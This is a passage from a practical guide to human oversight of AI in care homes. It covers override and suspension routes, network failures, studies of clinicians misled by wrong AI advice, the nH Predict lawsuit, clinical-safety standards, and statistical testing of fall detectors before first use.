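Some systems hold alerts while offline and deliver them in a batch when they reconnect. Each alert needs to show when the event happened, or a carer may run to a fall from four hours ago before one from a minute ago. The carer should continue her rounds until a test alarm from each detector has reached her handset.

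### Who can switch it off at night

A facility may be able to suspend software at the device, in the patient-record system or through the vendor. The table lists likely arrangements, but each facility should check its own and time how long suspension takes.

| Route | Speed | Who can use it at night | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the sensor or receiver | Seconds, once someone gets there | Anyone on shift, and often the resident | Still works, but a central screen may go on showing the old status |
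| Setting in the patient-record system | Minutes, for someone with the right permission | In a hospital, an on-call manager or IT worker; in a care home, perhaps nobody until morning | Staff may be unable to reach it, and printed or saved output stays in use |
| Request to the vendor | Minutes to hours, depending on the contract | Anyone with the support number and the authority to ask | Vendor can halt its central service, but the home may be unable to call or get confirmation |

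The local switch is best for one resident, but a carer has to visit 16 rooms to turn off 16 detectors. A setting in the record system can remove a faulty score from every chart at once. If only the manager has the password, though, the shift leader can't use her authority to suspend the software on her ward.

Sometimes only the vendor can halt software that runs on its own servers, and doing so may cut off other homes that rely on it. The contract should let the vendor halt the service for one home alone. It should also give a phone number that somebody answers at night, set a maximum time to act, and require the vendor to confirm which outputs have stopped.

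A home that cannot suspend the medication adviser in any of these ways can still tell its nurses to ignore it. This is a weak form of suspension, because the suggestions stay on the screen and a tired nurse may follow one out of habit.

### Silencing an alarm is an override

A carer who silences an alarm is overriding the detector, even if she doesn't think of it that way. Depending on the product, silencing may close one alert, mute the sound but leave the message on the screen, or stop new alerts as well. IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, uses "paused" for a silence with a time limit and "off" for one without. A fall detector that isn't a medical device doesn't have to follow that standard, so the buyer should ask what its mute button does.

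Suppose a carer silences a bed-exit alarm at 02:10 to take a resident to the toilet. The resident is back in bed at 02:20, but a call from another room distracts the carer and she forgets to turn the alarm back on. If the silence has no time limit, the resident is unprotected until the day shift arrives at 07:00, which is 4 hours and 40 minutes. If the alarm turns itself back on after 20 minutes, the resident is unprotected for 10 minutes. The drawback is an occasional unnecessary alarm when a trip to the toilet takes longer than 20 minutes.

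The limit should match the task the carer is doing. A home might let anyone pause an alarm for up to 20 minutes while they are with the resident, and require them to renew the pause in person. Anything longer would count as a suspension for that resident, which needs the nurse or senior carer and a fallback. Staff should also check the sensor's position and settings after several pauses in one night, because frequent false alarms make them slower to respond to real ones.

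According to Age UK's *Digital Fall Alarm product FAQs*, the wearer of its pendant can cancel a false alert by shaking it. This gives the wearer some control, but a shaking hand could also cancel a real alert, and Age UK offers a different set-up for people with epilepsy, Parkinson's or tremors. In a care home, a cancelled alert should still appear on the carer's handset and lead to a visit, because a confused resident may cancel the alarm while lying on the floor.

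### When the connection fails

A network failure can suspend software unintentionally. Alarm hubs that meet the European standard EN 50134 must detect connection faults, according to the advice site Living Made Easy. They also retry failed calls and switch to a battery when the mains power fails. A bedroom sensor that sends its data over the home's Wi-Fi may not meet that standard, so its buyer should ask for the same functions.

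The risk is more pressing than usual in Britain, where phone companies are due to finish replacing analogue lines with digital ones by January 2027. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare and the digital switchover* (2026) warns that many housing providers still have analogue alarm systems, which may become unreliable or stop working when the lines change. The Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* surveyed councils and found that a notable minority still had large proportions of analogue alarms. Under an agreement in the UK government's *Vulnerable people using safety alarms to be better protected*, phone companies must offer vulnerable customers an engineer's visit to test the alarm after the line has changed, and care homes should insist on the same test.

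Digital lines also need mains power. Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030* (2026) says that back-up batteries only have to support one hour of phone calls. It cites research by the consumer group Which? suggesting that 15% of households had lost their internet connection for an hour or more, and 8% for a day or more. Care homes may have better connections than households, but a back-up battery won't keep a phone line working if the broadband fails.

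Mobile networks are only a partial backup. In Australia, phones can now switch to a rival network during a disaster, but medical alarms cannot, according to Information Age's *Mobile networks finally get a disaster backup*. Testing a home's backup with a carer's smartphone therefore does not show whether the alarms would stay connected.

Recent failures of phone and internet services show the risks, although they did not involve AI. BroadbandSwitch.uk's *UK Phone Switch-Off Set for January 2027* (2026) reports that Ofcom fined Virgin Media O2 £23.8 million in December 2025 for failures that put vulnerable telecare customers at risk. Smith's *UK islanders lose phone access in power cuts* describes a woman living alone on the Scottish island of Berneray who had a heart attack at night during a communications outage and could not call for help. She walked to a neighbour who had a phone and was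 later flown away for treatment. Few residents who depend on a fall detector could have walked to a neighbour. The broadband company was waiting for specialist equipment to finish the repair, so a home should plan a fallback that it can keep up for days.

### The UK guidance on service failure

The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital telecare commissioning guidelines*, published on 8 October 2026, are for councils and others who buy telecare for sheltered and supported housing. Their requirements cover connectivity and resilience, service management, supplier assurance, and access to operational and performance data. The department issued two companion guidelines the same day, one for the centres that receive alarm calls and one for personal alarms.

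According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved*, the guidance recommends settling who does what in a service failure from the bidding stage onward. Suppliers should look for faults themselves and alert care providers, and buyers should confirm which duties are their own and which are the suppliers'. For a fall detector, the supplier's duty to look for faults is the most useful of these, because a sensor that fails at night could otherwise stay out of service for hours before staff notice.

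The guidance has limits as a model for AI, which it was not written for. A supplier can detect that a sensor has gone offline, but a sensor that is online and missing falls may show no fault at all. It also lacks the force of law. Kinnock (2026), in *Alarms*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in June, called the guidance non-statutory while the department was still drafting it. A care home that buys its own detectors can give the same duties legal force by putting them in the contract. With invented time limits, a clause might read:

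If a bedroom sensor sends no signal for five minutes, the supplier must call the shift leader within another five minutes and name the room. The call must go to a phone that does not use the home's broadband.

If all 16 sensors failed together and a carer was free to start the 48-minute round as soon as the call came, she would reach the last resident within 58 minutes of the final signal.

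## Preparing staff to use the override, and what trials show

A supplier may phone when a bedroom sensor stops sending data, but when the AI medication adviser recommends the wrong tablet, the nurse has to notice the mistake herself and act on it, perhaps while other residents wait. *Beyond Automation* argues that the AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers means little unless those people also have the time, information and independence to challenge the system.

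Researchers have tested whether clinicians notice wrong advice by deliberately giving it to them. Most randomised trials of diagnostic chatbots have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, and the participants are usually doctors. The results therefore apply only loosely to a carer on a night shift.

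### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got error-free suggestions, while the other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

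Physicians given error-free suggestions scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose suggestions contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The error-free group listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. Viewing the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

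Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so their scores on the cases with errors may have fallen by more than the average suggests. A commercial product should be wrong in fewer than half of cases, which would give its users fewer errors to catch but also less reason to look for them.

Long experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The error rate was unrealistically high and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so a hospital can infer little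 about its own radiologists from the size of the fall.

Distrust of machines would not solve the problem. In another experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to a machine or to a human expert. A carer who follows a wrong suggestion on a screen might also follow a wrong instruction from a manager by phone.

An older study from outside the laboratory, cited in *Black Box Warning*, examined heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat common in old age. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Blood thinners can turn a bruise into a serious bleed in a frail person who falls often.

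Staff can also be misled when an AI system gives no alert. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked unaided, but only 39% when they had AI prompts. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen cases with many AI errors. But fall detectors create the same temptation, since a carer who would once have checked on a restless resident may not if her handset is silent.

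These findings do not mean that AI assistance is harmful overall. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps more when its output is easy to check, such as a marked spot on an image, than when it offers a fluent conclusion that takes as much work to check as to reach. If this is right, an AI medication adviser should show the blood result or drug combination behind each suggestion, so that a nurse can look at it in a few seconds.

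### What the 45.5% figure measures

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI help. The paper treats this figure, which appears often in arguments about human oversight, as an example of the AI Act's oversight requirement failing, but the original experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

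Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals in China examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. This gave 8,000 readings under each condition. With AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the number of mistakes fell from about 1,020 to 290. The researchers counted a mistake as automation bias if the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. Automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 mistakes made with AI, or 45.5%.

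The figure is therefore a share of the mistakes that were left. It doesn't mean that clinicians follow wrong advice 45.5% of the time, or that AI spoils nearly half of their work. It misled them in 1.7% of all readings and corrected them in 10.4%. A hospital that dropped the software because of the 45.5% would have more than three times as many mistakes. (The very experienced mammogram readers also scored 45.5%, which is a coincidence.)

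To estimate how often wrong advice misleads people, it is better to look only at the readings in which the AI was wrong:

| Clinician without AI | Clinician with wrong AI advice | Share of all 8,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time (1.7 out of 7.0). Overall accuracy on these scans fell from about 77% to 67%. These figures may overstate the AI's influence, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In the third row, some clinicians moved from a wrong answer to a right one despite wrong advice, so some of the 132 would probably have switched from right to wrong without the AI's advice.

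The setting also limits the result, because the clinicians looked for a single injury, had no patient to examine and bore no responsibility for the outcome. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, and three had a patent related to the software.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. A care home manager therefore probably won't learn much by asking staff whether they rely too much on the software.

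### Nurses, alarms and older patients

Research on nurses suggests the same, though less precisely. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* cites a study in which caregivers using decision-support AI tended to follow its recommendations instead of interpreting them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often.

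Predicting falls is closer to the daily work of elder care, and software can be worse than nurses at the most important part, identifying the patients who will fall. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, a model for hospital patients identified 46% of those who fell, while the nurses' four-item assessment identified 58%. But the model wrongly flagged only 14% of the patients who did not fall, compared with 28% for the nurses' assessment.

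Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients fall. The model would flag about nine of the 20, along with 137 patients who don't fall. The nurses' assessment would flag about 12 and 274 others. A hospital short of staff might reasonably prefer the model, because it roughly halves the number of patients who need extra checks. But its nurses would have to understand that the model misses more than half of the patients who fall.

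Nurses may also have information that the software lacks. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital units to score how worried they were about each patient at the start of a shift. Across 3,185 patients, the nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Training should therefore teach nurses that a reassuring score from the software is a poor reason to dismiss their unease.

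Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, because staff learn to ignore the machine. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation of a model that many US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and the model still missed two thirds of sepsis cases. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, concludes that even accurate tools brought no benefit if they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue.

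If a fall detector raises four alarms an hour over a ten-hour night, a carer deals with 280 alarms a week. At three minutes each, they take 14 hours. If only one is a real fall, she will nearly always be right to assume that the next alarm is false. It is unsurprising, then, that the nursing assistants in the call-light study were often slow to respond. Telling staff to hurry would help less than moving the sensor or changing its settings.

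Drug alerts are harder to judge, because the number dismissed doesn't show whether prescribers ignored a valid alert or followed a false one. Prescribers dismiss many alerts, often with good reason, such as when an older patient has taken the flagged combination safely for years. But a doctor who clicks past 20 useless warnings can easily click past one about a failing kidney. False alerts can also do harm when prescribers believe them. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

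Using AI may also weaken the skills that staff need when it is off. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures, and Sánchez cautions that a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. A home that relies on manual rounds as its fallback should have staff practise them while the detectors are working.

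### Two sites with the same override rate

Khan and Saeed's advice to monitor how often doctors override a system is sensible if a sudden change prompts someone to investigate. The rate itself says very little about whether staff are catching errors. Imagine two hospitals that each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Staff at both override 150, so both report a rate of 15%:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
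|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 105 | 60 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 795 | 840 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Share of errors caught | 45% | 90% |
| Total wrong decisions | 160 | 70 |

Hospital B catches twice as many errors as Hospital A. Hospital A's staff would have made fewer wrong decisions, 100 in total, if they had accepted every recommendation. They catch more errors than they would by chance, since overriding 150 recommendations at random would catch only about 15, but they also reject 105 good recommendations.

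Hospital A's overrides prevent staff from accepting 45 wrong recommendations but lead them to reject 105 right ones. The overrides therefore do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (105 divided by 45). That may well be true of a wrong dose of blood thinner. It is less likely to be true of a suggestion to stop a sleeping tablet that has already caused two falls. At Hospital B, the overrides do more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than two thirds as harmful as rejecting a right one (60 divided by 90).

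Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* that rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice. In an earlier trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians, the median score was 76% for those who could use the model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 92%. Training that teaches staff only to be suspicious could lead them to reject good advice more often.

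If the override rate falls from 15% to 8% in a year, the software may have improved or staff may have stopped checking. To find out which, someone has to review the recommendations that staff accepted, which don't appear in the override log. A pharmacist who rechecked 100 of these at random would expect to find six or seven errors at Hospital A and about one at Hospital B.

### Pressure to stay close to the algorithm

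Staff may recognise an error and still let it stand if they could lose their bonus or job for overriding the system. A US lawsuit over a program called nH Predict partly concerns this kind of pressure. The program compares an older patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest health insurer. The company renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

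Patients' families sued in November 2023. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), they allege that the company improperly delegates its review of insurance claims to nH Predict. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article by a critic of the insurers, says that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the account is accurate, staff could in principle depart from the algorithm but had very little room to do so.

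The families also say that the insurer reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed, as Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports. The lawsuit's widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from these reversals, but only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint. At those rates, out of 100,000 patients with denials, 200 would appeal and at least 180 would win, while nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 denials. Families with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower. The plaintiffs also accuse the company of granting every appeal that reaches a late stage, which would raise the reversal rate however accurate the program was.

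UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides coverage. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. Care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care, but only a medical director, who is a physician, can deny coverage, after an individual review. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. It calls the allegations unfounded in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

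Both accounts could be partly true. Even if physicians make every denial, the coordinators decide which cases to approve and which to send to a physician. A target that discouraged coordinators from approving longer stays could affect patients even if the program itself denied nothing.

No court has yet decided which account is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but let the families pursue two based on their insurance contracts. The central question is whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

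The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on the program's design goals and its oversight by an internal AI Review Board. The company must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to hand over the source code. According to a Senate report cited in the order, the insurer's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but other changes at the company could have contributed.

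By August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a defence concerning premiums (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) allows arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action to continue into spring 2027. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

A care home can avoid the same pressure without waiting for the verdict. It should not set targets for how often staff agree with a system, or judge nurses by how closely their decisions match its output. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do it.

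### Which remedies work, and by how much

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews usually recommend remedies for automation bias without assessing how well they work. A few trials and simulations have measured the effects.

The most encouraging result comes from showing people how reliable each answer is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, which gave advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, and a reliability rating and traffic-light signal for each case. The researchers calculated the ratings from the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95%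 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14 points that the physicians in Pakistan lost to wrong advice, though the trials used different chatbots and the comparison is rough. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error, because a green light beside wrong advice could make a nurse more confident in it. The knee study is less encouraging. Its clinicians saw a colour-coded confidence level, and the researchers had warned them about low-confidence answers, but those answers still misled them most.

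Explanations of AI advice have had mixed results. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a study by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) that compared ways of presenting a language model's advice to physicians reading scans. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, and by 7.2% compared with a plain answer. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a December 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 points without explanations and still by about nine with them.

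Software can also withhold the answers most likely to mislead. The knee researchers calculated that hiding the AI's answer on 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced misled readings by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, but total mistakes by only 8.6%, from 290 to 265. They did not ask the clinicians to read the scans again. In another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding predictions helped when people were better than the software, but showing everything worked better when the software was better. Before asking for this feature, a home would need to know whether its own staff are better than the software.

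The value of training is harder to establish, because every physician in the Pakistani trial had received it. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make them immune, but not how they would have done without it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that adds practice, in which second-year medical students attend a lecture and then do an exercise with a chatbot. For care staff, the most relevant material is probably mistakes that their own system has made, such as the fall it missed behind a wardrobe door.

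These studies don't quantify the benefit of judging first, protected time or practice drills, but they help in deciding how to use them. When judging first, the nurse records her own decision before the software shows its recommendation. This slows her down and may make her cling to a mistaken first impression, which is one of the untested explanations for the poor result with GPT-4. However, it gives the home a record of each time the recommendation changed her decision, which an override rate can't provide. A pharmacist can then check whether the changes were for the better.

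Protected time is necessary but doesn't seem to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. At that pace, a nurse reviewing suggestions for ten residents would need more than two hours, which few homes could spare her. She could spend the full 12.5 minutes on suggestions about medicines that can quickly cause serious harm, such as insulin and blood thinners, and less on the rest.

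Practice drills matter most for machines, because a carer who can explain the emergency lowering device may still fumble with it in the dark. A home can run a drill on a night shift with a volunteer in the sling, and can use the same drill as an acceptance test before the machine's first use. If 24 staff each practise for 15 minutes four times a year, the drills take 24 hours of staff time a year. Agency workers need a shorter drill at the start of their first shift, including at least one press of the real button.

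For software, the drill should use invented residents and a mix of right and wrong suggestions. If five out of 20 suggestions are wrong, a nurse who rejects everything will catch all five but also turn down 15 right ones. The home should score both how many wrong suggestions staff catch and how many right ones they reject, and should keep changing the cases so that staff can't rely on remembering the answers.

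## The audit before first use

Training can't rescue a worker whose stop button fails, or a resident whose fall the detector never notices. A home has to look for such faults before anyone depends on the system, through a pre-deployment audit with six steps:

1. Read the manufacturer's evidence.
2. List the hazards in this building, with an owner for each.
3. Test the system's performance on local older people.
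4. Run it for a period without letting it influence care.
5. Test every stop and override, ending with a drill on a night shift.
6. Sign a decision to start, restrict or refuse.

The early steps cost least and put nobody at risk, so a bad product should fail there. The contract should make the final payment depend on the audit's result, because a manager who has already paid has a reason to explain failures away.

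In England, a care home can't rely on an inspector to do this audit. The care regulator, the CQC, doesn't assess or approve specific technologies, according to its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026). It does expect providers to assess the risks, monitor the AI's output and offer non-digital care to people who need it.

### What to ask the manufacturer

Much of the evidence on care technology comes from suppliers, and they measure outcomes inconsistently, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026) acknowledges. A buyer therefore has to ask who ran each test, on which version of the product and on whom. A claim such as "validated on 10,000 people" is of little use to a care home if the supplier can't say how many of them were over 85 or had dementia.

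In the United States, *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), suggests that buyers ask similar questions: how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will test or adjust the tool on a sample that resembles the buyer's own patients. The guidance warns that a tool built mainly on data from younger, healthy people may perform worse for older ones.

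Khan and Saeed list evidence that a manufacturer should hold for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, including performance in subgroups and tests across different institutions. The system should also log its model version, outputs and overrides. Many new products run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may be unwilling to share its documents later, so Khan and Saeed want contracts to make those documents a condition of supply.

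If the data contain too few older people, Cohen and colleagues want hospitals to pause the purchase or restrict the product's use until more data are collected from that group. They argue that human oversight can't compensate for the gap. A nurse can reject one bad recommendation, but she has no way of knowing that the software is usually wrong about people like the resident she is caring for. Some suppliers may offer to fill the gap with synthetic patient data. Cohen and colleagues would accept this only as a supplement to real data from several centres, because generated data aren't a reliable source of new facts about ageing bodies.

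### England's two clinical-safety standards

England's Data Coordination Board (DCB) standards already provide a structure for the first two steps. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system assesses its risks and writes a clinical safety case report, which argues from evidence that the product is safe enough to use. Under DCB0160, the organisation that installs the system does the same for its own site. Each keeps a hazard log and appoints a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety.

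In its report, the manufacturer may also make the site responsible for some risk controls, according to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. If one of these controls is a second worker standing by during lifts, the safety argument fails in a home with only one carer at night, even if every test in the report was sound. The buyer should look for these transferred controls first.

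NHS organisations have a right to request the report, and NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* extends this right to any health organisation considering a product. A private care home may not count as a health organisation, so it should ask for the report before signing and write the obligation to provide it into the contract.

The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says they don't adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, so buyers should check for new versions.

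It should be clearer whether DCB0160 applies to care homes. The review names social care providers among the organisations it covers. The official entry, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), includes adult social care in its scope but describes the users as "health organisations" and omits care homes from its list of settings. The standard also concerns products that provide electronic information for care, which plainly include fall detectors and medication advisers but may not include a robot that only lifts people.

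Its legal force is also limited for now, because organisations must only "have regard to" the standards, which broadly means considering them and having a good reason for any departure. NHS England expects future versions to be issued under newer powers that would make compliance compulsory.

Even hospitals often lack the documents. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in 2025. The replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital products. Of the deployments with assurance data, only 17.3% had safety case reports under both standards, and 70.1% had neither. Without these reports, a hospital can't show that anyone checked a product's safety, though the product may still be safe.

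The survey did not include care homes. They would probably do worse, since a home without nurses employs no clinician who could act as safety officer.

### The American guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission and CHAI issued their guidance on 17 September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. The guidance focuses more on how an organisation manages AI than on a safety case. It calls for written AI policies, a person in charge, staff training and a process for monitoring each tool. The closest thing to a product document is a "model card", in which the vendor summarises known risks, biases and limitations.

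A voluntary certificate followed in June 2026. It covers hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn it, according to its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

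Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that they had considered specifying who should sit on an AI committee. They dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. That flexibility would suit a nursing home too, but it means two certified hospitals may have tested the same product very differently.

| Document | Who produces it | What it should contain | Reach into care homes |
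|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 safety case report | Manufacturer | Product hazards, controls and evidence, plus controls passed to the site | Useful to any home that can obtain it |
| DCB0160 safety case report | Hospital or care home | Hazards and controls at this site | Adult social care is in scope, but care homes are not a listed setting |
| Policies under the US guidance | Healthcare organisation | Who governs AI, what vendors must disclose, how staff monitor it | Optional for nursing homes |
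| US certificate | Joint Commission | Confirmation that the organisation governs AI responsibly | Covers hospitals and health systems |

None of these gives a pass mark or a minimum number of older people to include in a test, so the home has to choose both.

### A hazard list with owners

The hazard list turns general risks into jobs for particular people. These entries are invented:

| Hazard | Control | Owner | Proof before first use |
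|---|---|---|---|
| Lift halts with a resident in the air | Emergency lowering device and a second hoist | Maintenance lead | One night worker lowers a loaded sling |
| Detector misses a slow slide from the bed | Rounds continue for residents who tend to slide | Night senior | Staged slides in three different rooms |
| Medication adviser works from an old prescription list | Nurse compares the lists after each hospital discharge | Lead nurse | Check of the last ten discharges |
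| Agency worker can't suspend the software | Temporary login at the start of each shift | Registered manager | Trial with an agency worker |

Each owner should be one person, not "the team", and needs the time and authority to keep the control working.

The third row is easy to neglect because sound software can still receive the wrong information. Oskrochi and colleagues mention QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator that gave patients wrong scores because of an error in how it matched medical codes. Clinicians had to review seven years' worth of scores. An auditor should follow a few real records from the home's system into the AI and check that every medicine, diagnosis and date arrives intact.

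### Eighteen falls out of twenty

A test on site has to be large enough to mean something. Suppose volunteers stage 20 falls in real bedrooms and the detector catches 18. Its sensitivity, the share of falls it catches, is 90% in the test. One common way to find the true values that are compatible with this result is the Wilson interval:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is 0.9, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. The midpoint is 0.836 and the margin is 0.137, so the plausible range is about 70% to 97%. A more cautious method gives 68% to 99%. In a home with 60 falls a year, the detector might therefore miss anywhere from two to 18. If it caught 180 of 200 falls, the range would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

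Staged falls tend to be too easy to detect. A healthy volunteer drops onto a clear floor in a quiet room, whereas a frail resident may slide slowly off the mattress and end up behind the door. The test should include slow slides, attempts to crawl and people who get up again, with the television on and the mattress pump running. Noise matters especially for acoustic sensors. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* reports that televisions and radios set off some systems, and that creaky floors in older buildings made others hard to place.

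### How an average hides the people most at risk

A detector can catch 90% of falls overall and still fail the residents who need it most. This table gives invented results for 200 falls recorded across several homes:

| Residents | Falls | Caught | Sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 85, no dementia | 120 | 115 | 96% | 91–98% |
| 85 or over, no dementia | 50 | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
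| Under 85, with dementia | 18 | 14 | 78% | 55–91% |
| 85 or over, with dementia | 12 | 6 | 50% | 25–75% |
| Everyone | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |

The average mostly reflects the largest group. Reporting results separately by age and by dementia would help only partly. The detector caught 82% of falls among people aged 85 or over and 67% among people with dementia, but it missed half the falls among people in both groups, which neither figure shows.

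A random sample will usually contain few people from the worst-served group, so the auditor should deliberately include more of them. The home should set a minimum number of cases for each group and treat any group below it as untested. In this example, the home could not rely on the detector for the oldest residents with dementia. Twelve falls are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but even at the top of the plausible range, the detector would miss one fall in four.

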